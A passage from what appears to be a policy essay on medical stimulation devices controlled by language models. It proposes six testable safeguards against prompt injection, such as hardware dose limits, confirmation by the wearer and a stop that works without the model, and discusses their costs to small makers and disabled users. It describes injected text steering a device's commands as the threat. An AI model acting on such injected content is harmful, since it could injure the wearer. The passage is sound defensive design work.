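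Makers must still address prompt injection despite this gap, because ISO 14971 requires them to control every hazard they can reasonably foresee, and years of published attacks have made this one foreseeable. But the rules include no shared test for judging those controls, so a maker can't know in advance what its reviewer will require. One reviewer might accept a good score on an injection benchmark, while another might insist that the model have no write access.

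### Six requirements that a reviewer could test

The following requirements are a proposal and do not come from any existing standard. They would apply to any device in which a language model can start or change an action and the worst sequence of commands could cause harm lasting more than a few hours. Each has a pass condition that doesn't depend on how well a particular model behaves.

1. Outside content must not determine which commands reach the control interface. The maker lists anything that content can still influence, such as a start time, and shows that every permitted value is safe. In the test, a program that returns the worst permitted answers stands in for each model that reads outside content. The device fails if any unlisted command or value gets through.

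2. The device itself must enforce its safe operating limits, including the total dose, and the software around the model must be unable to change them. The reviewer repeats the maker's bench test with the most harmful commands, and one reading above a limit is a failure.

3. Each start must need an action by the wearer that no model can perform, in response to a message that no model wrote. In the test, the model requests every permitted action but nobody responds. Nothing should start.

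4. The wearer must be able to put the device into its safe state without the model, the phone or the network, even while the device is acting on her body. The reviewer switches off the phone during the strongest permitted action and times the stop. The maker states the maximum time in advance.

5. The log must show where each value in a command came from. The reviewer picks 20 commands at random, and an investigator who has only the log must find the source of every value.

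6. A change of model must suspend write access until the maker has repeated the relevant tests. To test this, the reviewer installs a different version. The device should refuse its commands but still accept the wearer's own controls.

The third and fourth need adjusting for treatment that must not stop. In that case, a clinician's program continues without confirmation, and the safe state is the fallback program. The original headband would fail all six. The redesigned headband is meant to pass them, but a reviewer should accept only measured results from the finished product.

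### Cost and the burden on small makers

A start-up might not be able to pay for a second program, a separate limiting circuit and repeated testing, as a large manufacturer can, so a useful device might never reach the people it would help. In the EU, the start-up would also have to pay for class III assessment.

Some of the tests take little work. The bench test of the headband's gate, for example, takes only a few hours, and the maker doesn't have to repeat it when the model changes. Testing the whole system again with each new version takes much more work. A maker can reduce that work by giving the model less to do. If the model only recommends sessions and has no write access, none of the six requirements applies.

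Strict rules can also affect products they were not written for. The company in the European Ombudsman's case said that notified bodies and ethics boards had begun to cite the risks listed for wellness stimulators when they assessed medical and research devices. The company had a commercial interest in the outcome, but its account is still a good reason to base requirements on what a device can do and to state clearly which devices they cover.

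### Slower assistive devices

Requiring confirmation would burden disabled users most. Someone who uses a muscle stimulator to grasp objects 100 times a day would lose 5 minutes a day if each confirmation took 3 seconds. If she had to study a screen for 33 seconds each time, as volunteers did with the best approval screen in Hossain's study, she would lose 55 minutes, and the objects she wanted to pick up might have moved. She could reasonably decide that the protection is worse than the risk.

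A direct control that bypasses the model, such as a switch or a signal from another muscle, can avoid most of this delay. The extra step would then apply only when the model proposes a movement. The objection still holds for people who have no signal reliable enough for direct control. A clinician and such a patient could agree on an exception, limited to movements that are safe at any moment. A general exemption for assistive devices would be a mistake, because their users are often the least able to remove the device.

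### Home-built devices

Product law applies to people who sell or supply devices, so it hardly covers someone who builds a stimulator for her own use. Six people built Human Operator in one weekend. People with diabetes have built their own automated insulin systems from commercial pumps and shared code for years, partly because they did not want to wait for approved products. If regulated devices become slower and more expensive, more people may build their own, with no command gate.

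Regulators could reduce the danger by focusing on the parts that home builders buy, since few hobbyists design their own current source. Human Operator's pulses came from a stimulation unit, and a unit with fixed limits on current and total dose would protect its user from excessive stimulation whatever software she connected to it. The second proposed requirement could therefore apply to any stimulator sold with a programming interface, even one without a language model. The limits would not prevent a stranger's text from triggering a permitted movement at a dangerous moment, and a determined builder could remove them.
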